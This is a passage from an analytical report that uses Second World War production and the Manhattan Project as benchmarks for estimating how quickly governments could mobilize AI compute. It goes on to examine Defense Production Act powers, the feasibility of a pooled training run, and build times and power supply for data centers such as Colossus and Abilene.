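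Excess orders also waste materials, because manufacturers start more than they can finish and scarce steel ends up in half-built factories and incomplete weapons. The Soviet tanks without turrets resulted from this kind of overcommitment. Thomas Blaisdell, another member of the committee, argued at its first meeting that the government should set goals as rates of production instead of totals, which would have made such imbalances easier to see.

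The dispute came to a head that autumn, when the program for 1943 stood at about $93 billion. Nathan sent Kuznets's new analysis to Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization. The analysis recommended cutting the program and creating a board to make strategic and production decisions together. Somervell replied that the papers should be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He doubted that dollar totals were a sound measure of what industry could make, and he saw no need for the new board. The dispute was also about power, and Time's *Here Comes The Army* described Nelson and Somervell as struggling over who would be the real boss of war production.

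The economists got the cut they had argued for, but not the board they wanted. In November 1942 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced the 1943 program to about $80 billion. As a result, according to Hacker, the Army lowered its planned strength for 1943 and 1944 by 300,000 people, planned fewer armored and mechanized divisions, and issued units in training only half their equipment.

The early estimate of $60 billion for munitions and construction in 1943 was close, but somewhat low. A history quoted in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) puts that year's output of finished munitions alone at just under $60 billion. An analyst can run the same check on a national AI plan by adding up the electricity, memory and packaging that all announced projects need and comparing each total with the expected supply.

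### Priorities and the Controlled Materials Plan

The government still had to decide which factories got steel and other materials first. It initially rated each contract by importance, from A-1 down, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. But officials could avoid blame for delays by giving every contract the top rating. Main contractors, who could pass ratings on to their suppliers, also had good reason to choose the highest. Soon an A-1 rating was little more than what Landon-Lane and Rockoff call a "hunting license," which let a manufacturer look for materials but didn't guarantee them.

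The government responded in November 1941 by splitting the A-1 rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings up to AAA. A rating put an order ahead of others but did not reserve any material for it, so officials could give top ratings to far more orders than the available metal could fill. In 1942 the War Production Board tried to allocate many materials itself, firm by firm, but lacked the staff.

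The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, covered only steel, copper and aluminum. Seven claimant agencies, among them the War Department and the Navy, told the War Production Board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency a monthly quantity. The agencies had to fit their programs to that amount and divide it among their main contractors, who passed shares on to their own suppliers. Each share carried a number, and the mills filled orders that included one. Because the board allotted only metal it expected to be available, it could keep orders within supply.

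Many historians credit the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing American production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree, mainly because of when it took effect. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, partly because few people experienced in materials control would move to Washington. By then, they argue, the United States was already beginning to cut back munitions production. They suggest that the earlier delay may have been the time needed to build factories, and that the market did much of the coordination. They also see the plan as a retreat from central control, since it left most decisions to the agencies and contractors.

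The aircraft figures support part of this argument. In June 1943, the month before the plan became compulsory, factories delivered 7,061 aircraft, already 78% of the eventual peak. The plan can't explain growth that came before it. But aircraft output kept rising for another nine months, so the claim about cutbacks does not hold, at least for aircraft, and the plan could have helped with the remaining 22%.

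A government that rations AI chips could repeat the early mistake by promising priority to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and favored companies all at once. With fixed allocations, each of them would know how many chips to expect, but building a fab would take just as long.

### The atomic bomb project

The Manhattan Project had to invent a weapon as well as produce it. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that a uranium chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be working on such a bomb. Roosevelt received it in October and set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. The work remained small for two years. In 1941 a British study concluded that a bomb was feasible, and American leaders started to treat the bomb as a weapon for the current war.

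Roosevelt approved construction by the Army in June 1942, and General Leslie Groves took charge in September. In December, physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. The first test was on July 16, 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on August 6 and 9. The project took almost six years from the warning, just over three years from the approval of construction, and two years and seven months from the approval of the full-scale plants.

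The hardest part was making the explosive material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that the simplest bomb needs, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium can also fuel a bomb, and reactors make it from the common form of uranium, uranium-238. In 1942 nobody knew which process would work at scale. The project's leaders considered five: three ways to separate uranium and two kinds of reactor. They soon dropped one separation method, the centrifuge, and gave heavy-water reactors low priority, but they built full-scale plants for the other three processes at the same time. In 1944 they added another separation method, thermal diffusion.

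| Plant | Process | Construction began | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-10, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Pilot reactor for plutonium | February 1943 | November 1943 |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Magnets separate uranium by weight | February 1943 | November 1943; stopped for repairs, restarted January 1944 |
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium gas passes through thousands of fine barriers | Mid-1943 | Early 1945 |
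| B Reactor, Hanford, Washington | Full-scale reactor for plutonium | Second half of 1943 | September 1944 |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Heat separates uranium in tall columns | July 1944 | September 1944 |

S-50 started up about two months after construction began. The other plants took between nine months and a little over a year and a half, but starting up did not guarantee useful output. The magnets at Y-12 short-circuited, and workers had to send them back for rebuilding. K-25 was delayed because engineers were still developing its barrier material while the building went up. At Hanford, the reactor shut down within days because xenon, one of its by-products, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont had left room for extra fuel as a precaution, and adding it solved the problem. Hanford's first plutonium reached the bomb designers in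 Los Alamos in February 1945.

In 1944 the designers of the plutonium bomb found that plutonium from a reactor would detonate too early in the gun-type design they had planned. In July they turned most of their effort to a much harder design that squeezed the metal with explosives. Building the reactor faster would have brought the plutonium bomb forward only if the new design had also been ready sooner.

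Running several methods at once improves the chance of meeting a deadline. If three methods each have an independent 40% chance of working in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The methods at Oak Ridge also turned out to complement one another. By 1945, S-50 and K-25 were partly enriching uranium, and Y-12 then finished the enrichment. But this calculation doesn't hold if every method depends on the same missing item. Three rival chip programs that all need EUV light have little more chance than one if none of them can produce it.

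Groves could also bypass much of the ordinary competition for materials. He obtained the right to use the top priority rating, AAA, when he needed it. The project also borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for the magnets at Y-12, which would otherwise have required large amounts of scarce copper. Few projects could have had this treatment at the same time, for the same reason that A-1 ratings lost their value.

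The project cost about $2 billion through 1945, equal to 0.9% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 1944 or about 0.25% of total GDP over 1942–1945. Annual spending peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4% to Los Alamos. The United States could afford the project, but a smaller economy would have had to spend a far larger share of its GDP to build the same plants. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the "AI Manhattan Project" that Berg and Ho imagine would mostly buy a product that companies already know how to make.

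### Why successful cases make a poor sample

People remember Willow Run and the Manhattan Project because they eventually worked. A forecaster who averages the durations of such cases will get too low an estimate because of selection bias, since projects that took too long or never finished are missing from the sample.

Suppose ten governments start similar projects. Four finish in three years, three finish in six, and three never finish. A new project of this kind would then have a 40% chance of finishing within three years and a 30% chance of never finishing. A historian who studies only the projects that finished in time to matter in a war might see just the first four and report that such projects take three years. A historian who found all seven completed projects would still miss the risk of never finishing.

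The United States also had money, factories and the support of a government at war in the First World War, but most of its new production capacity came too late to be of use. *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning* (Devine, 2025) recounts that the War Department ordered 10,000 75-millimeter guns, of which 143 reached the front, and that no American-made tank reached it. Hacker estimates that production would have peaked around 1919 or 1920, but the war ended in November 1918. If the war had lasted longer, the same program might have been considered a success.

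Some programs failed in 1944, even as others succeeded. Production statistics list 6,792 bombers from Willow Run but only 14 P-75 fighters from Fisher Body, a division of General Motors. The Army had ordered about 2,500 P-75s before it canceled the program. Germany started nuclear research in 1939, before the United States did, but never built a reactor that sustained a chain reaction. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American estimates had predicted, but it had help from spies and already knew that a bomb was possible.

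The remedy is to choose cases by what governments decided at the start, before looking at how they ended. A sample might include every chip plant that a state funded in a given decade. Unfinished projects belong in the sample too, and one that has already run for five years can be counted as taking more than five. The three American cases below do not form such a sample, so their durations are better read as evidence of what is possible under very favorable conditions.

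| | US military aircraft | Willow Run bombers | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | May 1940 | Early 1941 | June 1942, after a warning in August 1939 |
| First output | Industry already producing 450 a month in May 1940 | September 1942 | July 1945 |
| Planned volume | 50,000 a year, raised to 60,000 in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943 | One an hour, or about 5,600 a year | No fixed number |
| Actual volume | 47,675 in 1942; 85,433 in 1943; 95,272 in 1944 | 24 in 1942; 1,291 in 1943; 3,991 in 1944 | Three detonated by August 9, 1945 |
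| Share of plan | 79% in 1942; 68% in 1943 | 23% in 1943; 71% in 1944 | Not applicable |

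## Using computers and models that already exist

American companies already own the chips and models that a military would want, so the US government can use them without building anything first. It can buy access like any other customer, order companies to serve it first, or pool their chips in one project. The delays on this route come from law, negotiation and the work of moving people and software, and most last months. A state with no AI companies can download a model whose developer has published its weights, the internal numbers that training produces.

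### What the US government can order

The main American law for directing industry is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains the powers in its Title I:

- The president can require a company to fill a defense order before any other. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.
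- He can make a capable company accept a contract it would rather refuse.
- He can allocate materials, services and facilities among users, on conditions that he sets. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the power since.

The priority power would be enough to put the Pentagon first in line for a cloud company's chips. Pooling computing capacity across companies, for example by reserving half of every large provider's capacity, would probably require the allocation power, which courts have hardly tested.

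None of these powers lets the government take ownership. The original act also allowed it to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government would need a different law to seize a data center outright.

To use the remaining powers, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would probably cause little delay, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

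Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for about ten months in 1990–1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't award new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. The act was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Trucker reports that a stopgap law President Trump signed on September 3 funds the government through December 11 and extends defense production authorities.

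In February 2026 the Pentagon came close to using the Defense Production Act (DPA) on an AI company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models without contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24 he gave the company until that Friday to agree, and threatened to invoke the DPA if it didn't.

Rozenshtein thinks the legality would depend on what the government demanded. If it wanted the same model on different terms, the broad wording of the allocation power would arguably favor the government. Its case would be weaker if it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without safety restrictions, because a court might see the retrained model as a new product, and the act doesn't clearly authorize the government to order a product that a company doesn't make. An order to retrain could also raise free-speech objections.

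No court decided the question. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, giving the military six months to switch suppliers. A company can challenge an order within days, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a government can force a developer to train a military model on schedule. But a threat can work without a court ruling, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

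The DPA also allows voluntary agreements, under which competitors can cooperate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust law. These would suit a project in which rival companies pooled their chips. The provision for them has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). However, the agreements take time to set up. According to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, those that Trump authorized for munitions makers in June 2026 had taken nine months to prepare. At that point, the companies had not yet solved any production problems together.

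### State direction in China

Chinese leaders can direct companies with less legal argument. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay from the Alexander Hamilton Society, describes a system of "civil-military fusion" in which private firms follow Communist Party direction. That should shorten the legal stage, though any estimate of how much would be a guess. The engineering stage would take about as long as in the United States, and Beijing could pool only the chips that its companies own or can rent abroad.

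Public money adds to that stock slowly. The essay mentions a state fund of one trillion yuan, or about $138 billion, for frontier technology. Spread evenly over its planned twenty years, the fund would provide about $7 billion a year, which is small compared with the cost of the American project that Berg and Ho imagine.

China could also steal a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that American companies guard their models' weights so poorly that China may not need to train its own model. Theft would let China skip the training run, but it would still need chips to run the model.

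### From the order to a working system

Running an existing model for the government is the simpler job. Engineers copy the weights to government-controlled servers, connect the model to the government's data and get approval to use it on secure networks. The Pentagon allowed six months for leaving Anthropic, which suggests roughly how long officials expect switching suppliers to take once users depend on a model.

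Training a new model on pooled chips is harder because the chips sit in many buildings and belong to competitors with different networks and software. Software written for Nvidia's chips has to be changed to run on Google's own processors, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Engineers also need trial runs before they commit a cluster of unprecedented size for months. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected.

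Pooling the chips would also take them away from serving customers. A training run that used all of them for 100 days would shut down most commercial AI services in the country, so a government would probably settle for a fraction of the chips and a smaller run.

Staff may be the hardest part to transfer. The DPA's priority power excludes contracts of employment, so the president can order a company to do the work but can't make its researchers stay. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location, where they would face strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Some would refuse, and the project would have to replace anyone who couldn't get a security clearance. The government would also have to guard the data centers against spies and sabotage.

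### How large a pooled training run could be

Berg and Ho's estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 rests on two separate calculations. One starts with money. At its peak, the Apollo moon program took about 0.8% of US GDP, which is about $244 billion a year today. They assume three years of such spending, 80% of it on hardware. In the first year, each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and this figure grows by a factor of 1.3 each year:

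0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10^9 × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second

They then assume a run of 100 days at 40% utilization. A final factor of two reflects the use of 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, which the chips can process twice as fast:

1.7 × 10^22 × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The arithmetic is correct, but Berg and Ho describe the result as about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. It is about 5,700 times their GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The 10,000 multiple fits their headline estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

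The other calculation starts with chips. Berg and Ho value the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and project purchases averaging $230 billion a year, based on the growth of Nvidia's sales. Together these come to about 27 million H100-equivalents. An H100's peak speed is 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so under the same assumptions as before:

27,000,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP

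Berg and Ho give about 3 × 10^29. Reaching that with 27 million chips would require 65% utilization, well above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. The difference equals only about four months of growth at the historical rate of 4.2 times a year, and the headline figure still fits the corrected result. The assumption about 8-bit numbers matters more, because both results would halve if the run needed 16-bit numbers throughout.

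For comparison, xAI used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3 in early 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing 4.2-fold a year since then, they should use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026. The proposed run, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, would be about 40 times larger. The trend would reach that size in mid-2029, so the project would be about a year and a half ahead, slightly less than the two years that Berg and Ho claim.

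The date now looks too early. The version based on spending needed Apollo-scale budgets from 2025, which the government hasn't provided. The version based on chips is more robust, because companies buy the chips whether or not the government acts. But a 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, before all the chips counted in the total have arrived. If the government started in January 2027 and needed nine months to reach an agreement with the companies, as it did with munitions makers, it would have no time for trial runs. The first half of 2028 is a more realistic date for a run of this size, even with strong political support.

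### The power estimate

Berg and Ho's figure of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low, because they appear to have reduced power use in proportion to utilization. With their inputs of 10,200 watts per eight-chip H100 server and 10% overhead, 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts.

Their allowance for newer, more efficient chips roughly halves that to 18.5 gigawatts, and multiplying by the 40% utilization gives 7.4 gigawatts. Servers rarely draw their maximum power, so the true requirement may be somewhat below 18.5 gigawatts, but it is probably much closer to 18.5 than to 7.4.

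The correction weakens their conclusion that electricity would not limit a single-site run. They compare the requirement with the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 and with two of the largest data center projects under way in 2025, in Abilene, Texas (3.4 gigawatts planned) and Homer City, Pennsylvania (4.5 gigawatts planned).

| Comparison | At 7.4 GW | At 18.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
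| Share of new gas capacity planned for 2027 | 84% | 210% |
| Extra power needed at Abilene, as a share of Texas's generating capacity | 3% | 10% |
| Extra power needed at Homer City, as a share of Pennsylvania's generating capacity | 6% | 29% |

Berg and Ho suggest using the DPA to requisition the extra electricity from nearby plants. The requisition power expired in 1953, so the government would have to rely on priority orders or the little-used allocation power. Taking 29% of a state's generating capacity would also be much harder politically than taking 6%.

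The government could avoid most of this by leaving the chips where they are. Chips in working data centers already have electricity. Engineers could train a model across several sites, although slower links between sites would make training less efficient. A state that wants pooled compute soon would therefore do better with several sites than with one giant campus, which would have to wait for new power plants.

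### Will governments take over AI projects?

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He expects officials to ignore the technology until a few alarming demonstrations convince them that it will decide wars, and then to act as suddenly as they did when Covid spread in March 2020. He thinks the security agencies will have to get involved because startups can't protect their models from Chinese intelligence. He imagines a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the Defense Department, possibly without formal nationalization. Their relationship would resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

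One argument against government control of AI is that the US never took over the electricity, steel or computer industries to protect its military lead, even though armies depend on them. It bought most of what it needed on the open market and kept only the last steps secret, such as the design of a bomber. If AI is a general input that becomes useful for war only when a military adds its own data and tools, the government can protect those and let companies run the models. But if a single model could design weapons and break into enemy networks on command, the government would have a much stronger reason to control it from the start. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much work it takes to turn a general model into a military capability.

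Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. The threat to Anthropic showed that the Pentagon was willing to coerce a developer. But the dispute was over contract terms, and when the company refused, the Pentagon decided to change suppliers, as a customer with alternatives would. The administration describes the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, in the language of a Manhattan Project, but it is a platform for scientific research at the national laboratories. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society essay, it has no mechanism for bringing in private-sector capacity on a large scale.

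*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalization has already begun, but it counts equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts as nationalization. Dolan's Reuters column *Automatic for the people?* notes that by June, senior US officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government acquiring shares. A small stake might give the government some influence, but it wouldn't provide any chips, so it does little to make a national training run happen sooner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this doesn't seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

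Past innovations provide a rough base rate for US government control. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways collected cases of important innovations since the 1880s, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. The US government controlled about 7.7 of 27.5 cases, or 28%, where control means making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The fractions come from cases with shared control. The share was 35% during wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects that cost the equivalent of a billion dollars or more today and 24% for cheaper ones.

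These numbers are imprecise because there are so few cases. The 95% confidence interval for the 28% runs from about 15% to 47%, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The classification is also debatable. The airplane counts as private because of the Wright brothers, although the US government largely directed aircraft production during the Second World War. By the same standard, AI might already count as a private invention, regardless of what the government does next.

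Another limit of the base rate is that it describes who controlled an innovation when it arrived, not how often a government takes over a mature private industry within two or three years. That is a much more specific event, so the probability of a full takeover by the end of 2028 should be well below 28% unless a war or a major attack changes the politics. A looser arrangement, such as a joint venture with security rules, is more likely.

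A government can buy a frontier model as soon as a company will sell it one, so whether it takes over AI companies matters less for estimating when militaries will use such models than people debating it suggest. A government needs a takeover only if it wants a larger model than any company would train, or wants to keep the best models from everyone else.

### States without a laboratory

A government with no capable developer can start with an open-weight model, run it on its own computers without an outside connection, and adapt it to its own data. No supplier can then cut off access or enforce limits on military use, as Anthropic tried to do. But the government still depends on others for the next model, and a developer that publishes its weights today can stop doing so.

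It is uncertain how far open models trail the frontier. The Alexander Hamilton Society essay reports that the benchmark gap between the leading Chinese and American models has shrunk from years to months. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so this gap also roughly indicates how far open models lag. The real lag may be longer, because developers can tune a model for well-known benchmarks without improving it as much on other work.

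Even a lag of months matters when the frontier moves quickly. Suppose the best closed models passed the working-week standard in autumn 2026, and the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months. For each lag in the left column, the middle column shows the task length an open model would have reached by then, and the right column shows when it would pass the standard.

| Lag of open models | Task length completed half the time, autumn 2026 | Reaches a working week |
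|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 hours | Early 2027 |
| 6 months | 13 hours | Spring 2027 |
| 12 months | 4 hours | Autumn 2027 |

The state also needs somewhere to run the model. If it can rent chips in a country it trusts, it can begin almost at once, but a military may not want to send secret data abroad. If it can buy chips, tens of thousands would take about half a year to arrive, and 10,000 H100s need only about 14 megawatts, which an existing data center may be able to supply. A government that ordered them in January 2027 would have them by summer. With a six-month lag, an open model that met the standard would already be available by then, and with a twelve-month lag, one would become available within a few months.

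## Building data centers and their power supply

A government that wants to run more chips than existing data centers can hold has to build new ones. Builders can finish a large data center in about a year, and a company that starts with an existing building can have chips running within months. Most of the delay comes from shortages, which in the United States usually means electricity and in China means chips.

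A data center's size can be measured by IT power, which is the capacity of its computing equipment alone, or by facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI puts facility power 20–50% higher, so a "one-gigawatt" site may have only about 700 megawatts for its computers. Figures in megawatts here refer to IT power unless labeled "facility power". Epoch bases its estimates mainly on permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. About 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

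### From bare land to working chips

A developer first needs a site and permission to build on it, which can take days or years. OpenAI is building a group of very large data centers called Stargate, the first in Abilene, Texas. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its* reports that the developer, Crusoe, applied to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant there and got its permit six days later. In New Jersey, the builders of a data center for Microsoft have repeatedly failed to get a "minor" air permit for their gas engines, and a "major" permit would take years.

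Local opposition makes this stage hard to predict. In an August poll, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area (cited in Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, which has a planned Stargate site, has banned future data centers.

The site also needs electricity. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests.

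A developer can avoid that queue by generating power on site, but then it has to wait for turbines. Large gas power stations normally use combined-cycle turbines, which capture waste heat to drive a second, steam-powered turbine. Lead times for these have reached seven years. The three main manufacturers lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and they don't plan to expand production much.

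Crusoe instead bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines, ordering the first ten in December 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes satellite images that show five turbines in place nine months after the order and a power plant that looked complete after 15 months. Other developers have since rushed to buy the same kind of turbine, so its lead time has grown too.

Grid power also passes through a substation, where transformers reduce the voltage. Abilene's one-gigawatt substation was nearly finished in January 2026, about 20 months after land clearing began, and looked finished by late July. If Crusoe ordered the transformers when work started, they took at most about two years to arrive, but it may have ordered them earlier.

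The building can be constructed at the same time. Abilene's Building 1 looked nearly finished, with its cooling equipment in place, 13 months after land clearing. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering them that month, and the building was fully operational about three months later. Where Epoch AI has no direct evidence, it allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation for interior work, chip installation and networking. For a later Stargate site in Texas, it allows six months after construction ends.

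Even an operational site may not be reliable. Cleanview cites a report in The Information that the Abilene site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for on-site power | 6 days, Abilene | Years for a major air permit, New Jersey |
| Grid connection | 2 years, Northern Virginia before the AI boom | Up to 7 years, Northern Virginia since |
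| Gas turbines | 9 months from order to the first five small turbines, Abilene | Up to 7 years, combined-cycle |
| Large substation | 20–26 months from land clearing, Abilene | No comparable case |
| Building shell | 13 months from land clearing, Abilene | 16 months, Huawei's site at Horinger, China |
| Cooling | 6 months from land clearing for 200 megawatts, Colossus 2 | Up to a year after the shell, Horinger |
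| Chips, networking and testing | 3 months, Abilene | Up to 15 months from shell to operation, Horinger |

The stages overlap, so adding up a column would overstate the total time. If the wait for a grid connection is seven years, that wait alone determines how long the project takes.

### The 122 days of Colossus 1

Colossus 1, the cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI (now SpaceXAI) trained Grok-3, has the best-known building time in the industry. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, say it was built from scratch in 122 days.

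xAI converted a former Electrolux building into its Colossus 1 data center rather than building from scratch, according to Epoch AI's dated log of the site, *Colossus 1*. Work began on April 24, 2024, and Epoch estimates that the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents 131 days later, on September 2. Chip installation was very fast, with the total rising from 25,000 in the last three weeks.

The figure also leaves out anything xAI did before construction began. Large chip orders usually take half a year to arrive, so xAI probably placed its order before then.

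Much of the permanent power and cooling came later. Workers had almost connected a second substation by March 2025, and a third by February 2026. The site's permit for gas turbines dates from July 2025, ten months after the first 100,000 chips were in place. In September 2025 workers were replacing the original air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and the site's estimated capacity was down by about a quarter until November. They had finished by February 2026, almost 22 months after construction began.

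A government could probably match the 122 days if it had a suitable empty building, chips already on order, and enough temporary power and cooling. The permanent site would probably take closer to two years.

### Colossus 2 and Abilene

xAI built its next site, Colossus 2, almost as quickly and on a much larger scale. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* relays SemiAnalysis's estimate that it took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with around 15 months for rivals.

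Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes the construction of an xAI data center. Land clearing began in February 2025 next to an existing building. Six months later, the site had enough chillers for 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines were not fully connected. The first chips probably came online in October, nearly eight months after clearing began. xAI had put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch suggests it may have done so to get faster approval.

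Abilene's first two buildings also had a head start from a 200-megawatt substation that dated from 2022. Without it, they would have had to rely on turbines that were only half installed when Building 1 opened. Cleanview says the two buildings went up faster than any others it has measured, taking 12 months from the first vertical work.

The next two buildings took longer. Crusoe started them in March 2025 and planned to finish in a year. Epoch estimates that they were operational in late May 2026, but Cleanview cites a Crusoe press release indicating that they were not yet online in June. By September 10, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings.

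| Site | Work began | First operation | Later milestone | Average megawatts added per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | 25,000 H100-equivalents after 4 months | 340 MW after 15 months | 23 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 15 months | 61 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 618 MW after 27 months | 23 |
| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | 42 MW after 20 months | 170 MW after 34 months | 5 |

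Sites have also opened later than outside analysts expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when several sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. Three of these forecasts can be checked against later evidence.

| Site | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's New Carlisle site, Indiana, built for Anthropic | January 2026 | March 2026, by Cleanview's estimate |
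| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | After September 10; probably around November 1 |

All three were about two to four months late, even though construction had begun long before the forecast. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that in April 2026 Epoch moved the expected opening of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November, after a post by Oracle implied that only the first two were running. A forecast made before construction starts, when a developer may not yet have power or permits, should allow for a longer delay.

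### Electricity in the United States

Builders started New Carlisle and Abilene at around the same time, but New Carlisle, which used the grid, reached a gigawatt first. Generating power on site therefore does not guarantee finishing first, and it is expensive. Cleanview gives a typical cost of $9–11 billion per gigawatt for a building with power and cooling but no chips, compared with $19.2 billion for Crusoe's sites, including their gas plants.

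Whether the grid is the faster option depends on the site. Amazon's site in this comparison had enough grid power available, but a developer who joins the queue in Northern Virginia may not get any for years. This gives an advantage to a government that can choose among many sites.

A priority order under the Defense Production Act could move one government data center ahead of other customers waiting for turbines, but it wouldn't add any turbines. If officials used such orders for everything, the orders would lose their value, as the wartime A-1 ratings did.

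The 99 AI data centers that Epoch tracks, most of them in the United States, have a combined facility power of 20.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the 18.5 gigawatts that a pooled run on the scale imagined by Berg and Ho would need. The US government would therefore need new sites mainly to keep expanding, to avoid taking chips from commercial users, or to have buildings secure enough for secret work.

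Small sites can open sooner because they need much less power. In November 2026 the developer Giga Energy said it expected to build a 60-megawatt data center in Texas in less than eight months, using factory-made sections, according to CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center with*. It had broken ground in July, and the schedule is still untested. A site of that size could hold more than 40,000 H100s, which may be enough to run a model for many military users.

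### A slow case in China

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, took 20 months from land clearing to its first working building, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only four months longer than at Abilene, but Horinger's first building has 42 megawatts of IT power, compared with 103 for Abilene's. Expansion has also been slow. In August 2026, nearly three years after work began, the site had 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

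The timeline for Building 4 suggests that construction was not the only problem. The building was structurally complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers, but Epoch found no sign that it was operational until May 2026. That 15-month gap is three times the 150 days that Epoch normally allows. The missing cooling towers explain part of it, and a shortage of chips could explain the rest, since a company has little reason to finish a building quickly if it has no chips to install.

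Chinese chips also deliver less compute per megawatt. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 had about 1,180 in June 2026. China therefore needs roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same compute. A country with ample power can supply the extra electricity, but it still has to make or import the chips.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers the share to 5.5%. Horinger's next large building is due around February 2028 and can reportedly hold 100,000 AI processors. Epoch expects it to add only about 37,000 H100-equivalents, because the chips are weaker and some racks will probably stay empty.

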